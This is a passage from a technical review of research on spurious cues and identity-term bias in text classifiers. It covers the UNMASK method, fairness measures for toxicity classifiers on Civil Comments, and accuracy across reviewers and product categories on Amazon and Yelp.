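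Both examples were selected, and the first edit makes the sentence ungrammatical ("keep loaf I made fresh"), which could change the prediction on its own. Still, they show that an ordinary noun can decide the prediction for some product reviews. Chew and colleagues compared the method with the neighbour score on SST2 and found it less precise. Annotators judged 40 percent of its top ten words spurious, against 60 percent for the neighbour score.

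The comparison between datasets has a more serious weakness for toxicity. It works only if a false cue is missing from at least one dataset. If people attack gay people both on news sites and on Wikipedia talk pages, "gay" will be important in both sets of comments and will look like a genuine cue.

### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, go further by combining an open-ended search with edits to real texts. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on CivilComments-WILDS and then searched for cues in six steps:

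1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 training comments in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A simple rule could be true whenever a comment contains "idiot" or "stupid".
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. After the removal of faulty rules and near-duplicates, 223 of the 1,695 proposals remain.
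3. A statistical test on 70 percent of the sample picks out rules that go with a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The link has to hold again in the other 30 percent. A ranking by strength, frequency and precision then selects ten rules.
4. The program looks at comments where a rule points to the wrong label, such as harmless comments that name a religion. It drops the rule unless the classifier makes the expected mistake more often there than on comments without the pattern.
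5. GPT-4o makes *counterfactual edits*, minimal changes that remove the pattern but leave the correct label as it was. It may not simply substitute a synonym. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the new text without seeing the old label.
6. The classifier predicts the label of both versions.

For an original text x, its edited version x′ and the label y that the pattern goes with, the effect of the edit is

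Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

If the probability of "toxic" falls from 90 to 45 percent, Δp is −45 points. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the average fall is more than 3 points and is statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

The advantage over a simple count is clearest on a different task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. One pattern there had an odds ratio of 10, the highest of the ten patterns, but neither classifier met the standard for using it. However, a pattern that fails the test may still have an effect. Removing this one lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that met the standard for BERT, but it failed because only 27 texts were available.

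### Ten patterns in Civil Comments

In all three training runs, both classifiers used all ten patterns that the search selected from CivilComments-WILDS. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points, for one run.

| Pattern | Contains annotated identity terms | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | No | −66.8 | −65.6 |
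| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | Yes | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms for racism or supremacy | Yes | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | Yes | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | No | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | Yes | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | Yes | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent "you" | No | −39.7 | −40.1 |
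| Interjections | No | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the ten contain identity terms, although GPT-4o saw neither the toxicity labels nor the identity annotations. Together they cover six of the eight identities in CivilComments-WILDS, all except male and female. This is much better evidence of reliance on identity terms than the counts are.

The sizes of the effects are less reliable. When a comment matched several patterns, the edit removed all of them. If a comment calls Muslims stupid, removing both words lowers the predicted toxicity, and the whole drop counts toward both patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each figure is therefore an upper limit. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, every pattern except interjections still passed for BERT, nine of the ten.

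The words with the largest effect are also ones that most people would want a toxicity classifier to use. "Idiot" is a genuine token, so the edit test evidently can't separate spurious cues from genuine ones. BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by 67 points on edited comments that were supposed to remain toxic. Perhaps BERT fails to detect hostility without an obvious insult, or the edits made the comments milder.

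A reviewer checked 50 of the edited comments and found that 49 had kept their label, but the label is binary, so an edit can make a comment less toxic without changing it. If nine of ten raters would call the original toxic and six of ten would call the edited version toxic, both are toxic under the threshold of 0.5, but a good classifier should give the edited version a lower probability. Attacks on groups also lose much of their offence without the identity term, so part of the fall in probability for these terms may be correct behaviour.

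### Using the patterns for a repair

Researchers can also use the rules instead of human annotations to balance the training data. For each rule, Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into four groups by whether the rule was true of the comment and whether the comment was toxic. They then retrained the model's last layer on equal numbers of comments from each group.

BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent with the nine rules that passed the stricter test, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 percent. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7 to 72.1 percent with all ten rules. Kirichenko and colleagues, who developed last-layer retraining, reported 70.1 percent using groups from human annotations. The search therefore seems to work as well as the annotations for raising worst-group accuracy, though the models being compared were trained separately.

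It is less clear that the identity terms produced the gain. Ravuru and Srivastava tried the same repair with other sources of rules:

| Source of the rules (BERT, last-layer retraining) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the statistical filter | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| Associated words with the statistical filter | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
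| UNMASK, all ten rules | 70.7 ± 2.8 |
| UNMASK, nine rules | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

The ten most associated words were all insults and none named an identity, but balancing on them still raised the average by almost 6 points. This is probably because every version of the repair also gives the classifier equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Before the repair, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, which it too often classified as non-toxic. Training on more toxic examples would help with that whichever words defined the groups. The difference between nine and ten rules is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that the stricter test improved the repair.

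The order reversed with a different repair, *product of experts*, which trains the main model alongside a simple model that sees only the suspected patterns, so that the main model learns mainly what those patterns can't predict. With this repair, worst-group accuracy was 69.3 percent using the insults and 66.0 percent using the UNMASK rules. Compared with the average of the simpler sources, the UNMASK rules made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. Weakening the link between identity and toxicity reduced false alarms, but the classifier also missed more abuse.

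### The disagreement over sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their search with BERT on IMDB and SST2, and found no pattern that BERT used. Ten patterns in each dataset passed the statistical tests, with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough texts to test eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST2 patterns. Removing these patterns lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of only 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST2.

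This only appears to contradict the neighbour score, which flags "liberal" and "flashy" on Amazon, because the two methods tested different words. Nearly all the film patterns consist of genuine tokens such as "terrible", "stupid", "superb" and "excellent". "Liberal" and similar words were never among them, so the edits provide no evidence about whether a sentiment classifier uses such words.

The search is likely to miss rare false cues because GPT-4o looks for patterns that recur within a batch of 40 texts. A word that occurs in one review in 500 would appear in only about one batch in 12, and almost never twice in the same batch. Even if GPT-4o proposed the word, the ranking by strength would place it below "terrible", which goes with one label much more reliably.

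A good classifier should also show only a small effect for a genuine word. The edit removes "terrible" but has to keep the review negative, so the new text must express the criticism in another way. If BERT detects the criticism in both versions, its prediction should hardly change. Its predicted probability may also have been too close to 100 percent for the change to show. In the logistic model used earlier, a fall in the score from 8 to 5 lowers the probability by only 0.64 percentage points, from 99.97 to 99.33 percent.

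Ravuru and Srivastava's own results count against their conclusion that the models have learned to ignore these words. All eight IMDB patterns had passed the earlier screening, so BERT made more of the expected mistakes when a pattern pointed to the wrong label. When the researchers erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the patterns, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1 to 72.2 percent. Erasing directions is a much cruder change than editing a word, but the model probably used some of what was erased.

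The neighbour score measures a change inside the model, which may not affect many predictions. RoBERTa may represent "liberal" much like a word of criticism and still classify a review correctly because the customer also wrote "excellent". Like the cue in the logistic model, the word would matter mainly when the other evidence is weak. The predictions that flipped when "bread" was replaced with "loaf" and "iPhone" with "ipod" suggest that this happens in some product reviews, but they don't show how often.

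The experiments also differ in model and data. The sentiment edits used a single training run of BERT and no Amazon data, while Chew and colleagues used RoBERTa on 50,000 Amazon reviews of many kinds of product. "Liberal" might correlate with a label in those reviews because of arguments about political books, and film reviews may not have the same correlation. Both results could therefore be right, because BERT may depend very little on any single opinion word in a film review while RoBERTa has picked up some irrelevant associations from Amazon.

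A direct test would be to remove "liberal" and "flashy" from Amazon reviews and compare the predictions with and without them over several training runs. The test should include plenty of short and lukewarm reviews, where genuine words are least likely to outweigh a false cue.

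## Tests of toxicity classifiers on comments that mention identity groups

Researchers suspected that toxicity classifiers relied on identity terms long before anyone searched for such cues automatically. Early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", so researchers began to compare a classifier's mistakes on comments about different groups. These comparisons show which comments a classifier gets wrong, but they often don't show which of several possible causes is responsible.

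### Template sentences

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If the share of toxic comments was similar to that in the test set, about 9.6 percent, then roughly 58 percent of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier could reduce its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. In Civil Comments, by contrast, most comments that mention gay people are harmless.

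To test the classifiers, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled each one with many different identity terms. In one harmless template, people of the given identity "are just like everyone else", while a toxic one begins "I hate all". Half of the resulting 77,000 sentences are toxic. Only the identity term changes within a template, so if a classifier flags the harmless sentence for "gay" but not for "European", the term must be the cause.

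Their summary measure adds up how far the false alarm rate for each term t is from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags. If the overall rate is 10 percent and three terms have rates of 5, 5 and 20 percent, their absolute differences from the overall rate add up to 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 points. The same formula can be applied to the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Both sums depend on the score at which the classifier starts flagging sentences, and both grow with the number of terms.

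Slides from a talk at Data Council, a data engineering conference, give a few individual toxicity scores. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. A site that flags everything above 0.5 would flag the sentence about the film festival but not the definition.

Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm from such mistakes depends on how the site uses the scores. If it removes every flagged comment, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" may be published sooner than others.

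Templates have correct labels by design, but they cover only the terms on the list and don't sound much like real arguments. A classifier could do well on them because phrases like "I hate all" are easy to recognise. Templates work best for finding large differences in how a classifier scores individual words.

### AUC within and across groups

AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, does not require a choice of cutoff. But calculating it separately for each group can miss bias between groups. Dixon and colleagues show this with a made-up classifier and comments that contain "tall", "average" or "short". The classifier gives all comments with "short" higher scores, whether or not they are toxic. Its AUC is 0.93 within each group but only 0.79 on the three groups combined.

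They proposed *pinned AUC*, which is calculated on comments about one group mixed with an equally large sample of all comments. In the example it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words. Borkan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later replaced it with three AUCs for each identity because pinned AUC also changes with the share of toxic comments in each group. In the names of the three AUCs, "positive" means toxic, "subgroup" means comments that mention the identity, and "background" means all other comments.

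- *Subgroup AUC* compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity. A low value means that the classifier can't tell them apart.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the identity with harmless ones that do. A low value points to false alarms about the group.
- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the identity with toxic ones that do. A low value points to missed toxicity.

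Six invented comments show why the cross-group measures are useful:

| Comment | Mentions Muslims | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate all Muslims" | Yes | Toxic | 0.95 |
| "You are an idiot" | No | Toxic | 0.90 |
| "Nobody wants to hear from you" | No | Toxic | 0.60 |
| "My Muslim neighbour runs the bakery" | Yes | Non-toxic | 0.70 |
| "I disagree with the mayor" | No | Non-toxic | 0.20 |
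| "The bridge reopens on Monday" | No | Non-toxic | 0.10 |

Three toxic and three harmless comments make nine pairs. The classifier orders eight of them correctly, so its overall AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Subgroup AUC is 1, because the hateful comment about Muslims scores higher than the one about the bakery. BNSP AUC is also 1. But BPSN AUC compares the bakery comment with the two toxic comments that don't mention Muslims, and the classifier orders only one of those two pairs correctly, so BPSN AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

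No single cutoff classifies all six comments correctly. A cutoff of 0.5 flags the comment about the neighbour's bakery, and a cutoff of 0.8 misses "Nobody wants to hear from you".

Borkan and colleagues add two *average equality gaps*, which compare comments with the same label. The negative gap is 0.5 minus the chance that a random harmless background comment scores higher than a random harmless comment about the group. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and values above zero mean harmless comments about the group tend to score higher. In the example it is 0.5. The positive gap is the same measure for toxic comments. These gaps can reveal a shift in scores that is too small to put any harmless comment above a toxic one. All five measures miss some differences, such as when one group's scores have the same centre but a wider spread.

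### Results for two public classifiers

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service. The table shows the first version's results on the template sentences and how over-represented each word was in toxic Wikipedia comments. A ratio of 6 means the word was six times as common in toxic comments as in all comments.

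| Term | Ratio in Wikipedia comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 4 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| gay | 6 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| lesbian | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| transgender | 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| heterosexual | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| bisexual | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| queer | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| black | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

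In 57 percent of pairs, the classifier gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence containing a different identity term. Judged by subgroup AUC alone, the classifier would have appeared to have almost no problem with the word.

The ratios only partly predict the errors. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall but caused few misorderings, while "heterosexual" and "bisexual" were less common in toxic comments than overall and still raised the scores of harmless sentences. The classifier may have treated them like "homosexual", which appears in similar contexts. The comparison is rough because the percentages for rare words are heavily rounded and Perspective's classifier may also have been trained on other data.

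Jigsaw added non-toxic text containing the affected terms to the training data for the later version. That version's BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

The results were worse and more varied on real comments from Civil Comments. Both versions tended to score harmless comments too high when they mentioned an identity. This bias was strongest for Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for men, Christians and Asian people. The later version did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text, but about the same as the earlier one across comments of all lengths. The results on template sentences, which are also short, therefore overstated the improvement.

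### How the 2019 contest combined the measures

The contest had to rank entries by one number. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes how it averaged each kind of AUC over nine identities with a power mean:

M_p = ((1/N) Σ m_s^p)^(1/p)

Here m_s is the AUC for identity s and N is the number of identities. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and a negative p gives the lowest values more influence. Suppose eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60. The ordinary average is 0.91, but with p = −5 the result is 0.83. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduces a dataset of hate speech, uses the same formula for ten communities.

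*Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023) gives the final step, a weighted sum of the overall AUC and the three power means:

Score = w_0 AUC + w_1 M_p(subgroup) + w_2 M_p(BPSN) + w_3 M_p(BNSP)

This scoring method penalises an entry that does badly on one identity, but a developer can't tell from the total score whether the classifier raises false alarms or misses abuse. Borkan and colleagues had warned that a single measure would hide such information.

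### The lowest accuracy of sixteen groups

In CivilComments-WILDS, Koh and colleagues replaced the contest score with worst-group accuracy after discussing the change with the dataset's creators. They object that subgroup AUC assumes a site can set a separate cutoff for each group. Accuracy measures the yes/no decisions a classifier makes with one cutoff for everyone.

The score is the lowest accuracy among sixteen overlapping groups, which pair each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, toxic and non-toxic. Splitting by label matters because a classifier could be 90 percent accurate on comments that mention Muslims and on comments that mention Christians, yet make mostly false alarms for one group and mostly miss abuse for the other. About 6,500 of the 15,224 toxic test comments mention none of the eight identities, so they don't affect the score.

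With standard training, DistilBERT was 92.2 percent accurate on average and 56.0 percent on its worst group. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava got similar results with BERT (92.6 percent on average, 59.0 percent on the worst group) and RoBERTa (55.7 percent on the worst group). Their runs confirm the original result, but all three models date from 2018 or 2019, so the results don't show how a recent language model would perform.

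A classifier with 92 percent average accuracy flags far fewer harmless comments than a coin flip would, even if it scores only 56 percent on its worst group. Flipping a coin for every comment would get about 50 percent in each group, but it would also flag half of all harmless comments.

The worst-group score is also imprecise. Only 520 toxic comments in the test set mention "other religions", and DistilBERT classifies 57.4 percent of them correctly, one of its lowest group accuracies. With so few comments, chance alone could move that figure by about 4 points in either direction. The score is the lowest of sixteen such figures, so it tends to come from a group whose accuracy was low partly by chance in that run, which lowers the score. This may partly explain why DistilBERT scored only 50.5 percent on the validation set, which is a third the size of the test set.

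### Which groups come out worst

Koh and colleagues designed the test with false alarms in mind, but the low scores under standard training come from toxic comments that classifiers missed. DistilBERT did badly on toxic comments about other religions, and Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT did worst on toxic comments about Christians. This is probably mainly because toxic comments are rare, so labeling an unclear comment "non-toxic" is usually correct.

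When Koh and colleagues gave toxic comments in CivilComments-WILDS the same total weight in training as harmless ones, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0 to 69.2 percent, even though training used no identity information. The training set has about 7.8 harmless comments for each toxic one. For an ideal model that outputs correct probabilities, this weighting has the same effect as lowering the cutoff for calling a comment toxic from 50 percent to 1 / (1 + 7.8), or about 11 percent.

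They publish accuracies for all sixteen groups only for a related method, which adjusts the weights of the two labels during training to keep their losses similar:

| Identity mentioned | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments | Non-toxic test comments | Toxic test comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.4 | 75.1 | 12,092 | 2,203 |
| Female | 90.0 | 73.7 | 14,179 | 2,270 |
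| LGBTQ | 76.0 | 73.7 | 3,210 | 1,216 |
| Christian | 92.6 | 69.2 | 12,101 | 1,260 |
| Muslim | 80.7 | 72.1 | 5,355 | 1,627 |
| Other religions | 87.4 | 72.0 | 2,980 | 520 |
| Black | 72.2 | 79.6 | 3,335 | 1,537 |
| White | 73.4 | 78.8 | 5,723 | 2,246 |

The classifier flags about 28 percent of harmless comments that mention Black people, about 27 percent of those that mention white people, and about 7 percent of those that mention Christians. The similar rates for Black and white people suggest that the classifier reacts to arguments about race in general, not only to the names of frequently attacked groups.

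The groups rank differently when compared by the share of flags that are correct. Based on the table, the classifier correctly flags about 1,220 toxic comments that mention Black people and wrongly flags about 930 harmless ones, so 57 percent of its flags are right. For Christians, it correctly flags about 870 and wrongly flags about 900, so 49 percent are right. A moderator who looks only at flagged comments would find a higher share of mistakes among those about Christians, even though a harmless comment about Black people is almost four times as likely to be flagged. This happens because a much smaller share of the comments about Christians are toxic.

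### What the cutoff can and cannot change

Lowering the cutoff for labeling a comment toxic catches more toxic comments but causes more false alarms. Worst-group accuracy counts missed toxic comments and false alarms equally. Koh and colleagues note that a real site may prefer one kind of mistake to the other, especially since harmless comments are much more common.

Changing the cutoff for the classifier in the table can improve its worst-group accuracy only slightly. Its lowest accuracy is 69.2 percent, on toxic comments about Christians. A lower cutoff would raise that figure but reduce the 72.2 percent accuracy on harmless comments about Black people, so no single cutoff could raise worst-group accuracy above 72.2 percent. These figures are averages over five training runs, so small differences between runs could shift that limit slightly. A separate cutoff for each group would avoid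 this conflict, but the site would have to detect which groups each comment mentions and decide what to do with comments that mention several.

The classifier is worse at telling toxic from harmless comments when they are about LGBTQ people than when they are about men or women. For comments about LGBTQ people, its accuracy is 76.0 percent on the harmless ones and 73.7 percent on the toxic ones. Changing the cutoff would raise one figure and lower the other, so even a cutoff chosen just for this group would not get both above 76 percent.

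Instead of relying on a fixed cutoff, a site can send comments to a human moderator when its classifier is unsure. Koh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure could make accuracy on minority groups even worse. A classifier can be confidently wrong about comments in these groups, and those comments would not be sent to a moderator.

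### Four groups instead of sixteen

Many papers merge the identities and use only four groups: toxic and non-toxic comments, each with or without an identity mention. LaBonte and colleagues count the comments this way. Scores from this version are not comparable with scores from the version that keeps the identities separate, although both are called "worst-group accuracy on CivilComments".

The sixteen-group classifier above shows how much the choice of groups can matter. Its average accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 75 percent on toxic comments that mention an identity and 86 percent on harmless ones that do. (These averages count a comment more than once if it mentions several identities.) The 75 percent average includes the 69.2 percent accuracy on toxic comments about Christians. If the classifier does at least as well on comments without a mention, its four-group score would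 be about 75 percent, almost 6 points higher than its sixteen-group score, with no change to the classifier.

The four-group score could also be lower because it includes toxic comments that mention no identity. A classifier that relies on identity mentions would probably miss more of these comments, and the sixteen-group score would not reflect these errors.

Even two four-group scores may be based on different definitions of a mention. The dataset's ready-made field for "any identity" includes psychiatric illness and other identities that are not among the eight. Comparing scores therefore requires checking how the groups were defined and whether the researchers chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, as Bell and colleagues did for every method they compared.

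### Is the benchmark itself valid?

A benchmark is a dataset and a way of scoring methods on it. Bell and colleagues began their study after noticing that a method can do well on one benchmark for spurious correlations and poorly on another. In earlier published results, the best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects and animals in different settings.

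They propose three criteria for a useful benchmark. *ERM failure* means that standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), produces clearly different accuracies for different groups. *Discriminative power* means that different training methods get different worst-group accuracies. *Convergent validity* means that the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do and less like dissimilar ones.

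To decide which benchmarks are similar, they use K, the difficulty score described earlier. It compares the probabilities that a model with extra weight on small groups (RW) and a normally trained one (ERM) give to the correct labels Y of the worst group's texts X:

K = log [P(Y | X, RW) / P(Y | X, ERM)]

With natural logarithms, K for a single comment is about 1 if the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 68 percent and the ordinary model gives it 25 percent. In a check on the bird photographs, K fell when the researchers covered the misleading backgrounds with noise and rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background.

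The convergent validity score is based on how closely the worst-group accuracies of 22 methods correlate between each pair of benchmarks. A valid benchmark should correlate less with another the more their K values differ, so the score is how much the correlation falls per unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | ERM failure (spread across groups, points) | Discriminative power (spread across methods, points) | Convergent validity | K |
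|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The spreads are standard deviations. ImageNetBG, another image benchmark, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The suspected cue is a negation word. MultiNLI meets the first two criteria, but its agreement with other benchmarks is unrelated to K. Reweighting also makes the model fit the worst group slightly less well, so the link between negation and the label is probably not the main source of difficulty. This fits Joshi and colleagues' argument that a word like "not" differs from an irrelevant cue because it affects meaning.

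Civil Comments meets all three criteria, but its pass on the third is weak evidence. K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing values from BERT with values from the network they used for images. The only other text dataset in the study is MultiNLI, which they had judged invalid, so they left Civil Comments out when they tested whether the most similar benchmark is a good guide to choosing a method. The same warning seems to apply to Civil Comments' convergent validity score of 0.30, which must rest almost entirely on comparisons with image benchmarks.

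Civil Comments could also meet the first two criteria even if a classifier ignored identity terms completely. Toxic comments are rare, so standard training gives very different accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, and methods that balance the labels get different scores from methods that don't.

### Possible causes of a low worst-group score

Under standard training, the shortage of toxic comments explains more of the low score than an identity shortcut does. In the test set, about 15 percent of comments that mention other religions are toxic, compared with 11 percent of all comments. A classifier that treated these mentions as a sign of toxicity would be more likely to catch the toxic comments among them. Yet DistilBERT's accuracy on those toxic comments was among its lowest, and balancing the labels alone brought a 13-point gain.

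The false alarms that remain after balancing are better evidence for a shortcut. The classifier catches a larger share of toxic comments about Black people than about any other group, and it also wrongly flags a larger share of the harmless ones. This would happen if the mention itself raised the toxicity score. But the same pattern could appear without a shortcut if harmless comments about race are angrier than other harmless comments and therefore harder to distinguish from toxic ones.

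Koh and colleagues raise this possibility. One way to check it would be to train a classifier only on comments about a single group. If that classifier also made many mistakes, the comments would probably be hard to classify whatever the training data. The researchers could not do this because the groups are too small. Comments about Black people, for example, make up less than 4 percent of the training set.

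Wrong labels can also produce a low score, especially for rare classes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are truly toxic and raters mislabel 5 percent of the toxic comments and 5 percent of the harmless ones. They would label 140 comments as toxic, of which 95 are toxic and 45 are harmless. A perfect classifier would then agree with only 68 percent of the toxic labels, but with more than 99 percent of the non-toxic labels. The 68 percent is close to the worst-group accuracy of the balanced classifiers. Raters may also disagree more about comments that mention some groups than others, which would lower the scores for those groups further.

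A high score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a cue can produce correct answers. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) trained classifiers on Waterbirds that correctly labeled 92.0 percent of the images of waterbirds on water backgrounds. When Mansouri pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2 percent with other water backgrounds and 40.6 percent with land. The 79.6 percent accuracy on toxic comments about Black people could likewise depend partly on the mention of the group.

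Editing comments can separate some of these explanations. If replacing "Black" with "tall" in a harmless comment removes a false alarm, the identity term contributed to it, even if the comment is also hard to classify or its label is doubtful. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits showed that identity terms affect the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa on this dataset. Making such edits to the harmless comments that a classifier flags in each of the eight groups would show how many of the false alarms depend on the identity term.

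## Tests on new reviewers, other text sources and large language models

A shortcut does the most damage when a classifier is used on text unlike its training data. In the tests on identity groups, most of the training and test comments came from the same platform. But a shop has to classify reviews by new customers, and a news site may use a classifier trained on another site's comments. Accuracy can also fall on new text because the words are unfamiliar, the labellers used a different definition, or the text is harder to judge. A drop is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one.

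### New reviewers on Amazon

Koh and colleagues built Amazon-WILDS to test classifiers on customers who wrote none of the training reviews. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to predict star ratings from one to five, then measured its accuracy on 75 reviews from each test customer. Average accuracy was 71.9 percent, but it ranged from 12 to 100 percent across customers and was 53.8 percent for the customer at the 10th percentile.

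Some of this variation is luck. Suppose the classifier had a 71.9 percent chance of being right on every review, whoever wrote it. Its accuracy on 75 reviews would still vary between customers, with a standard deviation of

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. Koh and colleagues calculate that the customer at the 10th percentile would then score 65.4 percent. The real figure is almost 12 points lower, so some customers' reviews must be harder for the classifier than others'. If the underlying accuracies follow a bell curve, their standard deviation would have to be about 13 points.

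The classifier could have learned habits of the customers in its training data, such as their sign-off phrases. Koh and colleagues tested it on other reviews by those same customers, and its accuracy was 74.7 percent on average and 57.3 percent at the 10th percentile. They had picked the customers at random, so the training customers and the new ones should be about equally hard to classify. Training on a customer's other reviews therefore raises accuracy by about 3 points. Part of that gain may be legitimate, since one customer may use "fine" for four stars and another for three. Most of the variation in accuracy remains among customers in the training data, so personal habits can't explain it.

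A shortcut learned from everyone's reviews, such as treating "movie" as criticism, could lower accuracy for familiar and new customers alike. Accuracy could also be low for both groups if the text of a review gives little indication of its star rating, which is the explanation Koh and colleagues raise. For example, one customer complained about fading shoes and gave five stars. Another might write "Love it, works perfectly" and give four stars because they never give five. A classifier that predicts five stars for this second customer will be wrong nearly every time. Something like this probably happened with the customer for whom accuracy was 12 percent, since random guessing among five ratings would be right 20 percent of the time.

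Uninformative reviews and personal rating scales seem the more likely main cause, but there isn't enough data to be sure. Koh and colleagues had too few reviews per customer to train a separate model on the difficult customers. Giving all five star ratings equal weight in training lowered the 10th percentile slightly, to 52.0 percent, so the problem isn't a shortage of some ratings, unlike on Civil Comments, where a shortage of toxic comments was the problem. A simple check would be to ask people to guess the stars of the worst-classified reviews. If they did no better than DistilBERT, the cause would be the text of the reviews.

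Koh and colleagues ran a similar test with BERT on Yelp reviews. Average accuracy was 71.5 percent, almost the same as on Amazon. Accuracy at the 10th percentile of customers was 56.0 percent, and chance alone would give 60.1. Chance has a larger effect on Yelp because each customer has only 25 test reviews. After allowing for that, the underlying accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 13 on Amazon. The Yelp model was trained on about four times as many reviews, from many more people, which may have helped.

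### Later years and other products

Training on older Amazon reviews lowers accuracy on newer ones only slightly, at least up to 2018. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018, where it got 76.0 percent right. A second model, trained on reviews from the later period, was at most 1.1 percentage points better on the same test years. On Yelp the largest difference was about 3 points.

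Comparing two models on the same test set matters because some reviews are easier to rate than others. When Koh and colleagues trained BERT on reviews of books, films and television, kitchen goods and electronics, it correctly rated 75.4 percent of new reviews in those categories. On categories it had not been trained on, its accuracy ranged from 69.4 percent for luxury beauty products to 91.2 percent for gift cards. The classifier probably did better on gift cards than on books because gift card reviews are easier to rate.

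The largest loss that Koh and colleagues mention was on clothing, where a model not trained on clothing reviews scored 75.2 percent and one trained on them scored 83.0. On pet supplies, the corresponding scores were 76.8 and 78.8 percent. Most other categories showed a smaller gap or none, though some of the category-specific models had much less training data, which would hide part of the loss.

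Unfamiliar vocabulary could explain the clothing result without any shortcut. "Runs small" is a complaint about a shirt, but the phrase is rare in reviews of books and kettles, which the model was trained on. A product word that the model had wrongly learned to treat as praise, such as "Cuisinart", hardly occurs in clothing reviews, so it can cause few errors there. The model loses whatever help the word gave, but the word causes errors only in text where it appears and no longer goes with praise.

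Training on more varied reviews improved accuracy for toys and garden products, but not for the Kindle store, which sells books. With the total number of reviews held constant, a model trained on four categories classified 80.9 percent of toy reviews correctly, compared with 77.6 percent for a model trained only on books. For garden products, the scores were 79.7 and 75.5 percent.

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern with BERT and 50,000 Amazon reviews from each of seven categories. Accuracy changed little between reviews of men's, women's and baby clothing but fell sharply when a model trained on baby clothing was tested on music.

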